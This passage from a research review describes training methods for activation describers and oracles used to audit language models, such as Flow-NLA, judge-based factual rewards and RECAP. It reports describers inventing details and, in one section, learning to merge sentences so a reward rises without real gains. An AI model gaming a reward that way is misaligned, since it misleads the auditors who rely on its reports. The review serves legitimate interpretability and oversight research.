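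The easiest change was to double the strength of the injected vector. Bauer and colleagues suspect that language models give little weight to any single token, so an activation at ordinary strength has too little influence on the answer. Doubling it raised their score for avoiding invented details from about 79% to 85%, more than a third of the full recipe's improvement. The new questions had at first made invented details more common, because an oracle that makes more specific claims has more chances to be wrong. Most of the gain in specificity came from the new questions and the extra layers.

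None of these changes trains an oracle to indicate when it can't determine an answer. Bauer and colleagues suggest two further sources of data that they haven't tested. One is questions about topics that recur in many NLA descriptions of the same activation. An NLA's guesses also cluster on common answers, so these questions could pass its prior on to the oracle. The other is activations from fine-tuned models, which might make the oracle better at finding differences between models but could also create the blind spots that Bersia and Gaintseva found.

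### How a true description can earn nothing

The reconstruction reward has a different fault, which better questions can't fix. Lek and colleagues show that it gives no credit for some true information, even when the reconstructor is perfect.

Let v be an activation and u the reconstructor's output, both of length 1. As before, the squared error is

‖v − u‖² = 2 − 2 v·u

The reconstructor sees only the description d, so it has to choose one u for all the activations that lead to d. If v̄_d is the mean of those activations, the average error is

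2 − 2 v̄_d·u

The dot product is largest when u points in the same direction as v̄_d, where it equals the length of v̄_d. The lowest possible average error is therefore

2 − 2‖v̄_d‖

The reward depends only on the mean of the activations that a description leaves possible, so two descriptions that leave very different sets get the same reward if those sets have the same mean.

For the four equally likely directions in the earlier example, the formula gives:

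| Description | Information | Length of the mean | Lowest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 0 | 2 |
| "East or west" | 1 bit | 0 | 2 |
| "North or east" | 1 bit | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| "East" | 2 bits | 1 | 0 |

The answer "east or west" conveys as much information as "north or east" but earns no reward. A describer that can tell horizontal from vertical but not east from west therefore gets no reward for reporting what it has read.

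Real activations will rarely cancel so exactly, and a useful description usually moves the mean at least a little. Lek and colleagues do not measure how much true information goes unrewarded in practice, so the example proves that the fault exists but not that it causes most invented details.

### Rewarding a description for removing noise

Lek's team replaced the reward with one that depends on the whole set of possible activations. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description together with a noisy copy of the activation,

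x = a·v + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

where ε is random noise. It has to work out which part of x is noise. The description helps if it rules out activations that would otherwise fit the noisy copy.

Suppose an activation points east, (1, 0), its noisy copy divided by a is (0.55, 0.5), and b is 0.6 times a. Without a description, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 51% to east, 44% to north and 5% to the other two directions combined. The best estimate is the average weighted by these probabilities, about (0.48, 0.41), and its squared error is 0.44. The description "east or west", which earned nothing before, is now valuable because it rules out north. East then has a probability of 96%, the estimate moves to (0.91, 0), and the error falls to 0.008.

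Flow-NLA adds up this benefit over many noise levels. With λ = ln(a²/b²), which is low when x is mostly noise and high when it is mostly signal, the reward is

R(v, d) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x, λ, d)‖² dλ, from λ = −8 to λ = 8

where ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise and E averages over random noise. Apart from a term that is the same for every description of v, this is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the activation given the description. With an ideal reconstructor, "east or west" earns about 0.69 nats more than no description, which is the one bit it conveys.

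The reward depends on the range of noise levels. With almost no noise, the copy reveals the activation, so every description scores equally well. With pure noise, the reward becomes ordinary reconstruction. An early version used a single random noise level per description, and the difference between matching and mismatched descriptions was only 0.003 near the clean end, compared with 0.625 near the noisy end. In the final version, noise levels in the middle of the range account for almost all the differences that determine which description scores highest.

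Lek and colleagues trained both methods on three models. Below, "utility" means the average score on their three tests, which involve predicting properties of the text, its true continuation, and whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

| Target model and reward | Utility | Assertion risk | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 84.1 | 83.7% | 1.63 |
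| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 83.3 | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, standard | 87.6 | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 88.3 | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, standard | 82.4 | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 81.1 | 72.8% | 0.75 |

With Flow-NLA, utility hardly changed, while unsupported and contradicted assertions fell by 9 to 17 percentage points and writing defects fell by a third to a half. This is the best result so far for a reward computed without the source text, but at least six in ten assertions still lacked support. Late in training, assertion risk was near or below its level after the warm start, so Flow-NLA mostly prevents the deterioration that standard training causes but does little to correct habits learned during the warm start.

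It is unclear why Flow-NLA helps with false claims. The argument about means explains why it might reward more information, but false details like "BANANA" can still help the reconstructor. Flow-NLA also differs from the standard method in scoring descriptions with a slowly changing average of recent reconstructors, which might make it harder for the describing model and the reconstructor to converge on misleading wording. Lek and colleagues caution that such differences limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the reward. A run with the standard reward and an averaged reconstructor would help separate the effect of averaging from that of the reward.

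### Paying for true claims

A more direct remedy is to check the description against the source text and reward what is correct. A July 2026 proposal uses a simple text search to find the share of names and numbers in the description that also appear in the source, and adds that share to the reconstruction reward. If a description mentions "Jake" and "17" and the source contains only "Jake", the share is 0.5.

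In an informal trial on one model, the Qwen3.6-27B NLA that had written "James" for "Mike", 800 further training steps raised this share from 12% to 42%. The FVE stayed at about 0.42, so the correct names were at least as useful to the reconstructor as the false ones had been. But the search recognises only exact matches, and the share can also rise if the describer names fewer things or more often uses names and numbers that appear in many texts.

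Bazzani and Mossing used a judge that can recognise a paraphrase. Claude Opus 4.8 received the source text, four sampled continuations and a group of descriptions, and gave each description a score s from 1 to 9. The describer's reward then became

reconstruction reward + β(s − 5)/4, with β = 0.0213

With this value of β, the judge's score accounted for about half the variation in reward. The judge penalized false claims heavily and rewarded true claims more if they were specific. It ignored claims it couldn't check, such as those about the model's inner state. Adding the extra reward for only the last 50 training steps substantially increased the accuracy of checkable claims.

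When Bazzani and Mossing applied such supervision throughout training, the descriptions became vague, even though the judge was instructed to give vague statements almost no credit. For a text about a Korean language event that mentioned Cornell, the ordinary NLA named UC Berkeley and Loyola in Chicago, while the supervised one wrote "likely university setting". This is an improvement if the describer could read no more than that from the activation, but it may also stop reporting details it can read but isn't sure of. The short version had a smaller effect, raising the vagueness score from 3.2 to 3.6.

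We can't tell from accuracy which of these happened, because it is measured only on the claims a description makes. A describer that leaves out its false claims becomes more accurate even if it reads nothing more from the activations.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* has less encouraging results. Dingeto first used two training methods to reward the released Qwen2.5-7B describer for making claims on which the reconstruction depended. Both raised the reward, but neither reliably improved results on the independent test, which changes one claim at a time. The share of claims that mattered went from 2.1% to 2.5% with one method and 2.0% with the other. The describers had learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed what counted as a claim in the reward.

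Having a judge pick the most truthful of five finished descriptions also helped little, lowering the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%. Selection can't help much if none of the five has the right name. In other experiments, with a much smaller target model, neither rewarding truth directly nor training explicitly against false statements made the describer's claims more precise.

### The cost of checking against the text

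Checking descriptions against the source text is convenient, but auditors want describers to reveal what the text leaves out. If the judge had checked the couplet's description only against its first line, "rabbit" would have counted as an unsupported claim. A secret word, or a language the model was about to switch to, would have counted as unsupported too. Lek and colleagues left the source text out of their reward because including it would favour what the text shows over what only the activation shows.

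Bazzani and Mossing's sampled continuations partly solve this problem, because a correct prediction about the coming text can earn credit even if nothing in the source hints at it. Exempting claims about the model's inner state also helps. Under these rules, a claim such as "The model suspects a test" carries no penalty, although it earns no credit from the judge and uses up part of the 150-token limit.

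Other hidden content has no such protection. If a vector for the sea is present while a model chats about its day, a description that calls the text a sea story is wrong about the text, even though it reflects something in the activation. Losing one point on the judge's scale lowers the reward by β/4, equivalent to about 0.005 of reconstruction reward. If mentioning the sea loses a point, it increases the total reward only if it improves the reconstruction reward by more than that.

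The one clear loss in Bazzani and Mossing's short experiment was that, after the supervised phase, the NLA became less likely to mention concepts the researchers had injected into the target model. The training texts contained no injected concepts, so the describer had probably learned to favor whatever a text would support. Its ability to name secret words did not fall noticeably. Still, anyone who adds a factual reward should test the describer on hidden content as well as accuracy, because a describer that only repeats the text would score very well on accuracy.

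### Rewarding the gain over another activation

A reward can discourage guessing without consulting the text if it subtracts what the same description would earn for a different activation. MILAN's score already discounts common descriptions of neurons, but only to choose among finished candidates. For an NLA, let v′ be an activation from another text. The reward could be

‖v′ − R(d)‖² − ‖v − R(d)‖²

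If all three vectors have length 1, this equals

2 R(d)·(v − v′)

Everything that v and v′ have in common cancels. If both come from word problems in which a girl gives away apples, describing that shared theme adds nothing to the reward, which depends only on the part of the rebuilt vector that distinguishes the two problems. Such a reward would therefore address the usual error, in which a description gets the theme right and the details wrong.

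As when measuring separation, v′ has to come from a similar text, or describing the theme alone earns a reward. But if the texts are so similar that they share a detail, the model earns nothing for reporting that detail and may do better by inventing a difference. As with ordinary reconstruction, consistently false details could still earn the reward.

The equivalent for an activation oracle would be to reward how much higher the correct answer's log probability is with the matching activation than with a different one. This difference also grows when the different activation misleads the oracle, so the reward would also need a term for accuracy with the matching activation.

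Nobody appears to have tested either reward on its own. Bauer and colleagues came closest, using reinforcement learning with a rubric of five criteria, one of which was whether an answer changed when the activations came from a different context. Their results were mixed and don't show what that criterion contributed. Lek and colleagues compare paired sources that differ in a detail, but only for evaluation.

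### Training a describer to admit uncertainty

A describer would often do less harm by writing that it can't tell than by inventing a detail. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* proposes training describers directly to do this. Torrielli and colleagues call the idea complementary to their work on existing oracles. Neither group tested it, and there seems to be no published experiment in which a describer learned calibrated refusal.

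There is some reason to expect it to work. The confidence numbers that oracles wrote were useless for separating right from wrong answers (AUC 0.40 to 0.53), but Torrielli and colleagues also measured the probability that each oracle gave to five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high". The probability of "very high" had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.81, so it carried information about the oracles' reliability that the written numbers didn't. Torrielli's team suspects that chat training had taught the oracles to sound confident. These results all come from the secret-word task and may not hold for other questions.

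One possible reward asks the oracle for an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and subtracts (c − 1)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when c equals p, so the oracle does best by reporting its true chance of being right. A researcher could then treat any answer below a chosen confidence level as a refusal.

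But an oracle can be calibrated without reading the activation. If 60% of users who ask for programming help use Python, an oracle that always answers "Python" with 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated. To prevent such answers, the threshold for refusal would have to be higher than the success rate of the best guess made without the activation, and that rate differs from question to question.

Another approach is to include refusals in the reference answers. A researcher could train probes for a set of facts and use "cannot tell" as the reference wherever the probe fails. This would correct datasets that answer every question, whether or not the activation contains the answer. But if a probe fails because the information is present but hard to extract, the oracle might learn to refuse in those cases too. Pairing questions with unrelated activations would be easier, but the oracle could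 learn only to detect mismatched topics and still invent a patient's name when the activation comes from a clinical summary.

### Changing the target model

If the activation doesn't contain the name, no reward can teach a describer to read it. Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, therefore trains the target model to keep chosen facts available in its activations. During training, small linear classifiers predict those facts from the model's activations at one layer, and the model's loss includes their errors.

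On the template stories, new describers for the retrained models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the false wording that the reconstruction had relied on disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the classifiers had to detect which of 64 chosen words had appeared recently. A new describer's statements about these words were true 44% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. Any harm to the model's ordinary predictions was too small to distinguish from zero. A probe still did considerably better than the describer, so a fact can be easy to read from the activation but missing from the description.

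RECAP did not help with words outside the chosen list. Most of its effect disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers, though applying them at every tenth step preserved much of it. It is useful to a developer who knows in advance which facts should stay visible, but not to an auditor looking for an objective that nobody has thought to list. When Dingeto altered the content the model had been trained to store, the model's behaviour barely changed, so a describer could report that content accurately and still explain almost nothing about why the model acts as it does.
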